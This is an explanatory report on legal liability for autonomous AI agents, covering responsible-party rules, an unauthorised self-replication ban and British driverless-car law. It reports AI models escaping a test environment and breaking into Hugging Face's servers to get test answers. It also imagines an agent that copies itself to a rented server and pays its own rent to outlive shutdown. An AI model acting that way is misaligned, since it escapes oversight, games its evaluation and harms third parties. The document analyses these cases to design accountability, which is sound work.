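# Accountability for autonomous AI agents: assigning each agent a responsible legal entity and banning unauthorised self-replication

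## What the two proposals ask for and why

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running software. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers, and some have begun to let them pay invoices and negotiate terms. With few exceptions, courts can award damages and issue orders only against a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation that can hold duties, own property, sue and be sued. Two proposals respond to the fact that agents are not legal persons. The first would require every agent that someone puts to work to have a responsible party, a legal person who is legally answerable for the agent's acts. The second would prohibit an agent from setting up a working copy of itself without permission from a legal person entitled to give it.

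### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) compares how a chatbot and an agent respond to a request for help with a birthday party. The chatbot returns a list of things to consider, while the agent works out a theme, draws up a guest list and shops for the gifts.

The underlying model may be the same in both cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes an agent as a model with added software, above all tools, which are connections that let the model change a database, control a device or make a payment. Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent, but IMDA finds that they commonly describe one as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.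 The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space (which systems it can touch, and whether it can change them or only read them) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). Human involvement ranges from approving every action to, at most, auditing the record after the agent has finished the job alone.

An agent needs access to do useful work. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details, and notes that some agents run for hours with nobody watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models were often more likely to comply with harmful requests when working as agents than as chatbots.

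Agents also start and instruct other agents, called sub-agents. IMDA describes a common design in which one supervising agent calls on specialist agents as it would on any other tool. The specialists may come from different companies. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that the supervising agent picks them while the task is running, so no human chooses the combination.

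### The parties, in an invented case

In this invented example, a shop uses an AI purchasing agent to keep its shelves stocked. The vendor is the company that built the agent and sold it to the shop. The developer is the company that trained the model the agent runs on. The shop is the deployer, because it puts the agent to work, and also the principal, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. The employee who types in the week's instructions is the user.

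The purchasing agent starts a sub-agent to tidy up the order book, and the sub-agent wrongly cancels a supplier's orders. The supplier loses $200,000, but the shop can pay only $20,000.

One party can fill several of these roles. A developer that sells its own agent is also the vendor, and a sole trader may be deployer, user and principal at once. The word "principal" comes from agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, and it fits software imperfectly. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a legal commentary, explains that an agency relationship arises in American law when the principal agrees that the agent will act for it and under its control, and the agent consents. Courts are unlikely to treat a program as a person who can take on that role, and will more probably ask whether the human or company that deployed the program authorised what it did.

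### Why the two proposals come together

The simplest form of the responsible-party rule bars an agent from operating unless an identifiable legal person is legally responsible for it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use the term "thin identity" for the tie between each action of an AI and some human principal, and compare it to the checks banks use to identify their customers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) would create the tie with identifiers that investigators can trace to a legal person. Under this rule, lawmakers still have to decide which party is responsible, and whether it is liable only for negligence (harm from a failure to take reasonable care) or under strict liability, which applies however careful the party was.

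The second proposal would ban unauthorised self-replication, in which an AI system sets up another working copy of itself, including the model and the software that lets it act. A sensible ban would cover only unauthorised copying, because authorised copying is ordinary engineering. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a fictional home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a customer's internet connection. If the customer or the provider has agreed to such copying, and someone records whose task the copies are doing, the copies raise no new question of ownership.

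In a variation on the invented case, the sub-agent copies itself to a rented server, along with the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and pays the rent with money it earns online. The copy will keep running even if the shop cancels its subscription, the vendor closes the account and the developer cuts off access to its own machines. If the server account isn't under a real name, an investigator who finds the copy has no customer to look up. The copy is then an ownerless agent, meaning one that is still running but for which nobody can find a reachable responsible party. The responsible-party rule works only while each running agent has an owner, and uncontrolled copying produces agents without one.

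Fagan illustrates the same difficulty with an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and collects payment. If the record of who owns the newsletter disappears, nothing in the program makes it stop. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and does harm years later, when nobody responsible can be found. Fagan also discusses a column in which the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without human instruction, and that owners might be tempted to disown an agent on purpose and keep using its services tax-free. Fagan proposes using the rules of property law to find new owners for such agents.

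The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* warns that an AI system can multiply into thousands or millions of near-identical versions overnight. A court that can find an owner for one stray agent cannot do the same for a million of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls for a legal register of agents and predicts that unregistered agents capable of self-replication, together with slow lawmaking, would probably cause broad economic instability. This forecast comes from people promoting their own proposal, and its weight depends on how close present agents are to copying themselves unaided.

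The ban also needs the responsible-party rule. A copy is "unauthorised" only if some identifiable person had the power to authorise it and did not, and without a responsible party there may be nobody to punish for the breach. But even if the ban were perfectly enforced, agents could still end up without an identifiable owner, because owners die, records are lost, and criminals hide their links to the agents they deploy.

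### Why someone has to answer

The plainest reason for naming a responsible party is compensation. The supplier has lost $200,000 through another business's software, and the software cannot pay damages or appear in court. Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* makes the same point about agents that control a digital wallet, which can approve a fraudulent payment but bear no liability for it. If no legal person answers for the agent, the loss falls on the victim, who had the least say over how the agent worked. But naming a responsible party does not guarantee payment. If only the shop is liable, the supplier recovers a tenth of its loss and bears the remaining $180,000, because the shop is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay what a court would award. Arbel and colleagues add that a principal may also be dead, hard to locate or outside the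 court's jurisdiction.

Liability also gives people a motive to take care before anything goes wrong. A shop or vendor that expects to pay for wrongful cancellations will test the agent, narrow its permissions and perhaps require a human to approve any large cancellation. But Arbel and colleagues note that liability without a required traceable tie also rewards concealment, because anyone who uses agents risks being held liable and so would prefer, other things equal, that their agents' acts be hard to trace. This is probably the best argument for making identification compulsory.

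They also doubt how much this motive can achieve. A careful deployer often cannot predict what an agent will do during a task, and checking every step would cancel the savings that made the agent worth having. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart for an employee's violent rampage, and never the employee, who was best placed to prevent it. They conclude that the responsible-party rule will not be enough and that the law will have to penalise agents themselves as well as their principals. That conclusion assumes that agents have stable goals and respond to penalties. The responsible-party rule requires neither, so it can do some good even if this view of agents is wrong.

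Courts also need a way to stop an agent that is still running, since damages come only after the harm. A judge can order the shop to switch off its purchasing agent and punish managers who ignore the order, but an order addressed to the agent achieves nothing unless somebody with control of the account carries it out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, investigators could trace them to a company. Hadfield and colleagues warn that later attacks may be harder to attribute, for instance if agents without a human principal run on poorly monitored machines.

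Leibo and colleagues describe a way to hold an agent accountable without relying on an owner. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to satisfy a claim. They suggest that a court might likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The analogy is useful, but it depends on the authorities being able to seize the agent. Unlike a ship, an agent can copy itself to forty servers and be in all those places at once, so even this alternative to the responsible-party rule would require some control over copying.

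These reasons support holding different parties responsible. To secure compensation, the natural choice is whoever has money. To encourage care, it is whoever could have prevented the error. In the invented case that may be the vendor, which decided how sub-agents check their instructions before acting. To stop the agent, it is whoever controls the account or the machines on which the model runs. The shop is the obvious defendant, but it has little money and perhaps could not have prevented the error.

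### The case against new duties

Many lawyers think the existing rules will do. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, said at a congressional panel in October 2026, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*). The legal scholar Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay argue that courts have long attributed intent to corporations, which have no minds, and can likewise attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without treating the agent as a person (summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*). California already bars defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan notes.

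The objection is also practical. Many agents do only low-risk work such as sorting files, and a universal duty to register would burden all of them for the sake of a few. Hadfield and colleagues favour identifiers but concede that a central registry could expose sensitive information about agents and their principals, and that people would face extra checks to prove they are not agents. They would make the requirements stricter as the stakes rise, much as a person needs identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The SC Media commentary *Humans are the real AI risk* opposes detailed technical rules, arguing that the technology changes before regulators finish writing them. It prefers ordinary negligence law, with insurers pricing the risk. Blycha and colleagues want new infrastructure but warn that strict liability would discourage the use of agents if deployers had no practical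 way to manage or insure the exposure.

The existing-law view works well for the invented case as first told, because everyone knows who the shop, the vendor and the developer are. The supplier can sue, and the parties will argue about who was at fault, how to divide liability and how much is owed. The view is much weaker where nobody can say whose agent acted. Arbel and colleagues observe that nobody can begin to assess negligence until the AI that acted has been identified and connected to the human who sent it. Srinivasan adds that a deployer may not know which further agents its own agent called on. Rieke's fellow panellists thought liability was harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model, or when no person intended the harmful act. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* similarly argues that when an advanced agent acts independently, it may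 be hard to prove that any particular person or company was at fault.

The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues, roughly correctly, that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions begin when delegation turns into loss of control. On that view, the responsible-party rule mainly keeps ordinary liability law usable, and limiting it to agents that take consequential actions would answer much of the complaint about burdens. It is not obvious which actions count as consequential, though, since even an agent that plans a birthday party spends somebody's money.

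Artzt and deVadoss want the law to go further. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, they argue that duties should follow from the decision to delegate authority to a system, and that where several parties are involved, someone should explicitly allocate responsibility among them before anything goes wrong. The supplier would then know in advance whether the shop, the vendor or the developer would be responsible for a loss.

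## Choosing who answers: developer, vendor, deployer or user

The supplier in the invented case has lost $200,000 and needs someone to sue. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, as Dickinson Wright noted in November 2026, so the supplier would have to rely on rules made for people, companies and goods. It could claim for breach of contract or negligence, argue that the agent resembles an employee or is a defective product, or sue under anti-hacking laws. These claims reach different defendants, and the agent's autonomy creates a different obstacle for each claim.

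### Contract

The supplier's best claim is probably against the shop for breach of contract. The supplier would have to prove that the orders were binding, that the shop had no right to cancel them and that the cancellation caused its loss, but not that anyone was careless. The shop will have a weak defence in saying that nobody there decided to cancel the orders. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which, Dickinson Wright explains, an "electronic agent" can bind the business that uses it even if no human reviewed the deal. That rule concerns making contracts, but a court would have little reason to treat cancellations by the shop's software differently.

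A tribunal in British Columbia rejected a similar answer in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal awarded the passenger about C$650. Mondaq cautions that the decision does not bind American courts and came from a simple consumer dispute. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because it thought the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision does not make a company liable for everything its software does.

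Authority matters more when an agent buys than when it cancels. If the shop never authorised the cancellation, the orders arguably still stand and the shop still owes for the goods. FKKS, an American law firm, expects that whether a purchase binds the agent's user will depend on how much authority the user delegated and whether the way they set up the agent gave others reason to rely on it. FKKS also considers it unsettled whether a person has received notice of terms that only their agent "read".

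The supplier can recover only $20,000 by suing the shop, and it has no contract with the vendor or the developer. The shop has a contract with the vendor and could try to pass the claim on, but vendors write their terms to prevent this. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of agents now makes business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Customers will look for ways around such terms. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer, facing a bill of $100,000 instead of $1,000, might allege gross negligence to recover more than the contract's cap on damages.

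Japan's government publishes model contracts that encourage vendor and customer to agree in advance who bears which risk. Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* notes that these contracts do not cover harm to third parties, such as the supplier. The supplier never agreed to the vendor's terms, so they cannot remove any claim it has outside contract, and it needs such a claim to recover money from the vendor.

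### Negligence

Under negligence law, the supplier can sue a firm with which it has no contract. Keith reports that a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. The supplier could argue that the shop let software cancel orders without human approval, that the vendor let sub-agents act on unchecked instructions, or that the developer released a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions. It could also sue the employee who typed in the week's instructions, but few employees could pay $180,000, and an employer is already liable when its human staff are careless.

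The supplier's first difficulty is that it has lost money without any injury to a person or damage to property. Whether or not AI is involved, American and English courts generally refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the parties had some special relationship. The claim would be easier if the agent had switched off the supplier's freezers and spoiled its stock. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the law's focus on physical harm as one reason people have rarely managed to sue software developers. Another is that lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer must meet.

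A defendant is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, so the vendor of an autonomous agent may argue that nobody could have predicted this cancellation. Blycha and colleagues reply that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it came about need not be. One of the cases they cite is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left a paraffin lamp beside an open manhole and a boy who played with it was burned when it exploded. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns were an obvious danger of an unguarded lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

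By the same reasoning, a deployer ought to expect that an agent might exceed its instructions and do irreversible harm, because agents have already done so in published incidents. This seems right, and it makes an agent's unpredictability a reason to take more care. Blycha and colleagues extend the argument to agents that staff use without approval, because directors must inform themselves about what happens in their company.

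The supplier must still identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. This is simple enough against the shop, which could have required a human to approve large cancellations. It is much harder against a developer, as the legal scholar Weil shows in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, using the break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to get the answers to the test. Few claimants would start from a better position than Hugging Face, because OpenAI had identified itself, had published its decision to weaken the models' safeguards for the test, and could afford to pay.

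Weil still thinks that fault would be hard to prove. Relaxing the safeguards may have been reasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the value of testing a less constrained model. A claimant would also have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model. That would be difficult because developers cannot verify that a model has the aims they intended, and the defendant holds the evidence. A Californian court may soon have to consider what safeguards are adequate. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

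### Treating the agent as an employee

If one of the shop's employees had wrongfully harmed the supplier, the supplier could have relied on *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). This rule makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose, trained and instructed them carefully. The supplier would not have had to prove that the shop itself was at fault.

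An employer's vicarious liability requires an employee who has committed a wrong, and an AI agent owes nobody a legal duty that it could breach. Clifford Chance concludes that the rule fails when no human acted at the moment of harm. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. The firm concludes that a company therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent was acting for its own purposes. Losing that defence does not make the company liable, because someone who uses a tool carefully and still causes an accident is usually not liable. A supplier harmed by the company's agent would still have to prove negligence.

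Weil considers what would happen if lawmakers gave AI systems duties of their own in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A nightclub, as an employer, is liable when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Under such a law, OpenAI would probably be liable for its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because they were trying to get a top score on a test that OpenAI had set them. The shop's sub-agent was likewise doing its assigned job when it cancelled the orders. However, Weil thinks a company would likely escape liability if its agent pursued an unintended goal that it had picked up in training. Employer-style liability would then fail in the cases that most worry people who study loss of control.

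In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was the "agent" of the employers who used it. The alleged agent was a company, which can owe duties, so the ruling helps little when the agent is a program.

### Product liability

In a product-liability claim, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, so the natural defendants are the vendor and the developer.

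The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. The producer of a defective AI system is liable regardless of fault, which Clifford Chance compares to liability for selling a defective microwave oven. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, which makes it harder for a vendor to blame changes that occurred while the deployer was using the agent.

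None of this helps the supplier, because the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and some loss of data. It does not cover a company's lost sales. Clifford Chance identifies another gap, which would also affect individuals, when an agent that is not defective causes harm. A purchasing agent that makes one bad mistake in a hundred thousand orders may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, but that mistake still costs somebody money. The European Commission had planned an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue developers, partly through presumptions of fault, but withdrew the proposal after industry groups objected that it would overburden them.

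The directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defects in "any goods or electricity". Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) notes that this definition excludes many digital products. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposed extending the definition to software and AI systems and adding their developers to the parties that can be sued.

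It also suggests that, where proof is exceptionally difficult, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. That could help claimants when the defendant holds all the technical records. But the proposals exclude property used only for professional purposes, and the government will not decide on them before the final report in late 2027.

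American courts have historically treated software as a service and so kept it out of product liability, as SC Media observes, but this is changing. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death case about a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let product claims go forward without ruling on whether they were right. Even if an agent counts as a product, "strict" liability may be less strict than it sounds. Since the American Law Institute revised its guidance in 1998, courts often judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which Hyperdimensional describes as closer to negligence. Courts may apply this test to a complaint that the vendor's sub-agents check their instructions badly, because that complaint concerns design.

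### Computer-misuse law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 because of it can sue. The supplier has lost enough, but the sub-agent had the shop's permission to work on the shop's own order book. The Act would be relevant if the sub-agent had found a password and used it to enter the supplier's system.

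The supplier would then have to prove intent. Nobody at the shop intended the break-in or even knew about it, and in Weil's reading the Act was written for human intruders. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's equivalent law, arguing that a company cannot escape the consequences by claiming that an AI did it. OpenAI is contesting the case.

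Congress may remove the uncertainty through the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. Under the bill, companies that build agents and businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It had not become law when Dickinson Wright described it in November. The experts on the congressional panel that Keith covered warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent did something unlawful. Their warning matters for criminal penalties, which usually require a guilty state of mind, but much less for civil damages, which courts often award for harm that nobody intended.

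### Several firms' agents at once

In the routes so far, everyone knows whose software cancelled the orders. Suppose instead that the shop's agent passes the order book to a second company's agent, which wrongly marks the supplier as out of business. A third company's agent accepts this and cancels the orders. Artzt and deVadoss describe this pattern, in which later agents turn an early error into an irreversible act before any human has looked at the whole chain.

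The supplier now has trouble proving causation. Srinivasan explains that product-liability law's component doctrine assumes that a manufacturer chose its parts in advance. Here the first agent chose the other two during the task, so a court would have to decide whether that agent's developer "assembled" a product from parts it never selected. The supplier could sue all three companies as joint wrongdoers, but to show what each contributed, it would need records of what the agents sent one another.

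AB 316, the Californian statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is of limited help in deciding who answers. Since 1 January 2026 it has covered anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, but Mondaq stresses that it is narrow. It creates no strict liability, and defendants can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and how far others were at fault. Each of the three companies can therefore still blame the other two.

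Blycha and colleagues call the wider problem the "legal attribution gap". The technical protocols that agents use can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. The gap also affects benefits, since it may be unclear who owns the data or earnings that an agent produces. The concept supports the case for a register that Blycha and colleagues designed, and they probably overstate how widely the gap applies. In the original case, a court could fill it by reading the contract between the shop and the supplier. The gap is real when agents choose one another at run time, because there may then be no contract between the first company and the last.

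### Attributing conduct without making the AI a person

Gervais and Nay, who compare agents with corporations, think much of this difficulty comes from asking the wrong question. As Mondaq summarises their white paper, they separate three ideas that people conflate in debates about AI personhood. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. Attribution concerns how courts assign intent and responsibility, and does not depend on status. Courts already infer a defendant's intent from behaviour, and hold people to the objective meaning of their words, whatever they privately meant.

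To decide whether an agent's conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal purpose, Gervais and Nay propose that a court weigh five factors:

- Autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did. The shop asked for a tidy order book and got cancelled orders.
- Goal persistence. If the supplier's system had refused the cancellation and the sub-agent had tried again by another route, its conduct would look more deliberate.
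- Inducement of reliance, or whether the designers built the system to earn trust or emotional engagement. This matters more for a companion chatbot than for a purchasing agent.
- Opacity, or how well anyone, including the designers, can explain or reconstruct the behaviour.
- Deployment context, such as a high-risk setting or vulnerable users. A shop's order book would score low.

According to Mondaq, these factors are not yet an established legal test. They would help most in a hacking case, where the claim is difficult because no human intended the break-in. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* cites Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven, who also thinks that agents require no fundamental change to existing law. It also reports doubts that agency law's model of clear delegation of authority describes how people and AI systems influence each other.

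The argument from corporations has a weak point. Courts usually find a company's intent in the humans who work for it, but in the cases at issue no human had the relevant intent. Courts would have to treat the software's own behaviour as the source of intent. They could take this new step, and Gervais and Nay give reasons why they should, but it goes further than the comparison with corporations suggests.

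The factors are also more useful for deciding whether to treat conduct as intentional than for choosing who pays for it. Gervais and Nay leave several candidates, and the supplier needs to know which of them is liable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, an article on the law site Just Security dated 2 December, Rossini (2026) argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Developers seem the hardest to hold liable. The shop has contractual obligations to the supplier, but the developer may never have heard of the supplier and can argue that the vendor and the shop decided what its model was allowed to do. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also argues that the law must change before AI companies will be held accountable for what their systems do.

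### Duties that British regulators already enforce

British regulators say that existing duties apply to agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement dated 30 October by the regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications, explains how current law covers personal AI agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers saying that firms should meet the applicable requirements before launching a product and check later changes against them, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

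Individual regulators followed on 24 November, the week Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI or bought it. The FCA added that a business cannot avoid needing authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Malcolm (2026) wrote for the data-protection regulator, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, that organisations developing, deploying or integrating consumer agents must be able to demonstrate continuing compliance with data-protection law. The competition regulator confirmed that Meta had amended its consumer terms after discussions.

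These statements matter more than general assurances because the regulators can act before anyone has suffered a loss. But the duties mainly protect consumers and personal data, and a business with a commercial loss would not ordinarily recover damages under them. The duties also don't settle how liability is divided among developers, vendors, deployers and users. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that, in the joint statement, the regulators ask businesses to think about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

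### Four candidate rules

A legislature could assign liability in advance to whoever controls the agent, whoever profits from it, the developer, or several parties jointly. For each option, it would have to choose between negligence and strict liability.

The choice changes what the supplier collects. Suppose that only the vendor was careless, that the vendor and the developer can pay in full, and that courts award this kind of loss. Suppose also that a rule based on profit divides liability by what each firm gains from the agent in a year, and that this is $30,000 for the shop, $6,000 for the vendor and $4,000 for the developer. The supplier would then receive these sums towards its $200,000:

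| Who is liable | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the agent (here, the shop) | $0 | $20,000 |
| Whoever profits, in proportion | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| The developer | $0 | $200,000 |
| All three, jointly | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The case for making the controller liable is that it chose the agent's task and permissions. SC Media argues that an organisation which gives an agent unrestricted access to its databases, with no approval step or monitoring, has made a business decision and should be responsible for the consequences. The argument is especially strong for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), because the publisher loses control of them after release. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a similar proposal by Harvard researchers to sort AI systems by their risk and by whether an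 accountable owner exists. But firms often share control. Legal 500 points out that a supplier with a general right to update its service can add functions that its customer never assessed.

A controller with few assets also has little reason to take care under either standard. Suppose a wrongful cancellation has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $4,000, and a human approval step costing $3,000 a year would prevent it. The step would benefit society overall, but the shop will skip it because it can lose no more than $20,000, which makes its expected payout only $400 a year.

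The two standards differ more when the shop is solvent. If the approval step caught only half the errors, it would cost $3,000 and save $2,000, so a court would probably not find the shop negligent for leaving it out. The supplier would then bear its own loss under negligence. Under strict liability the shop would pay for that loss, and would have to count that cost when deciding whether to use an agent at all.

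The case for holding whoever profits liable rests on fairness and on the idea that businesses can spread losses. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes a similar reason for strict product liability, that manufacturers can absorb losses through insurance or pass them on to all their customers. Making a profit doesn't show that a firm was careless, so the rule suits strict liability better than negligence. Its weakness is that everyone in the chain profits, so the firms would argue over their shares.

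Weil favours strict liability for frontier developers, as tort law imposes for activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care, such as keeping wild animals. A developer can correct a fault once for all its customers and can usually pay damages, and victims would not have to prove what careful training looks like. The argument is strongest for events like the Hugging Face break-in, where the developer was running the agents itself. It is much weaker for the shop's order book, because the developer cannot see what permissions the shop granted, and a shop that knows someone else will pay has less reason to set them carefully. SC Media opposes requiring perfection, because no model can resist every attempt to misuse it. It would instead hold vendors liable for known and foreseeable failures that they chose not to address.

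Joint liability lets the supplier collect the full amount from any liable firm, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. It suits chains of agents, where an outsider can hardly work out who contributed what. Under negligence, the supplier must still prove that at least one firm that can pay was at fault. Under strict liability, the supplier doesn't have to prove fault, but a developer with a trivial part in the error might pay the whole $200,000 because it is the richest firm and the easiest to find. A legislature could reduce this risk by limiting each firm's liability to its share of the fault, but the supplier would then bear whatever the shop cannot pay. It could also presume that the company whose agent selected the others is responsible, unless that company's records show otherwise.

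A combination looks better than any one of these rules. The deployer could be strictly liable to outsiders for consequential actions, because it decided to delegate and an outsider can usually find it. The vendor and the developer would be jointly liable with it where their carelessness contributed, and developers would be strictly liable only for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The supplier could then claim $20,000 from the shop without proving fault and pursue the vendor for the rest. The main objection, raised by Blycha and colleagues, is that strict liability could deter deployers who cannot insure the risk. They treat strict liability for deployers as an open question.

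## How the law handles cars, drones, trading programs and animals

Laws already cover things that act without a person deciding every move. A driverless car can hit a cyclist, a trading program can flood a market with orders and a dog can bite a visitor, all without anyone intending it. In each case the law has to make someone responsible for the harm, provide a way to find them, compensate the victim and have a fallback if whoever is responsible can't be found. Existing rules do this in different ways, and some would suit AI agents much better than others.

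### Driverless cars in Britain

Britain compensates victims of self-driving car accidents under one statute and regulates how the cars drive under another. Compensation falls under Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, *Automated vehicles*, which has been in force since April 2021 and applies to vehicles on a government list. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim. The victim does not have to prove that the car was defective or that anybody was careless, or wait for the companies to settle who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence, gives the car's producer and the careless driver of another vehicle as examples.

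The insurer has few grounds for refusing to pay. It can refuse a policyholder who made software changes that the policy prohibits, or who skipped an update they should have known was safety-critical. A pedestrian hit by the same car still gets paid, and the insurer has to seek the money from the policyholder afterwards. If the pedestrian was partly to blame, a court reduces the payment, and the 2018 Act calculates the reduction as if the car's behaviour were the insurer's fault. The attempt to treat an AI agent as an employee fails because software cannot be at fault, and the Act's rule avoids that problem.

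The insurer must pay for death, injury and property damage, with a cap on property claims. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the supplier in the hypothetical case would recover nothing for its $200,000 of cancelled orders unless lawmakers also widened the definition of damage.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions. Every authorisation must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the manufacturer or the software developer, which must be of good repute and financial standing. The authorisation takes effect only when the entity's name is on a public register. According to the Act's explanatory notes, the entity must also appoint a manager responsible for giving regulators the information they require. A car that travels with no responsible person aboard also needs a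 licensed operator, a role the notes compare to a bus company's.

Software cannot commit a traffic offence, so the test under the 2024 Act is whether a human who drove the same way would have committed one, assuming nobody could prove anything about that human's state of mind. Speeding would count, because a court can convict a speeding driver without evidence of intent. The regulator can then order the entity to prevent a repetition, fine it, or make it compensate other road users, even for "inconvenience or annoyance". Under the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the person in the driving seat commits no offence because of how the car drives itself, though they must stay fit to take over.

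If the entity ceases to exist, or the regulator has no way left to serve a notice on it, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice. The car then loses its legal status as self-driving, and an injured person would still claim compensation from the insurer.

Much of the 2024 scheme does not operate yet. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the consultation on the draft closed only on 9 September 2026. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May, but Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that no operator in London had completed the first stage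 by early September.

Uber and the British company Wayve therefore launched their London service on 3 September with ordinary private-hire licences. These require a driver, who for now stays legally responsible throughout the journey, including for what the software does. The insurer-pays rule probably doesn't apply to these cars, because under the 2018 Act a car is not "driving itself" if a person needs to monitor it.

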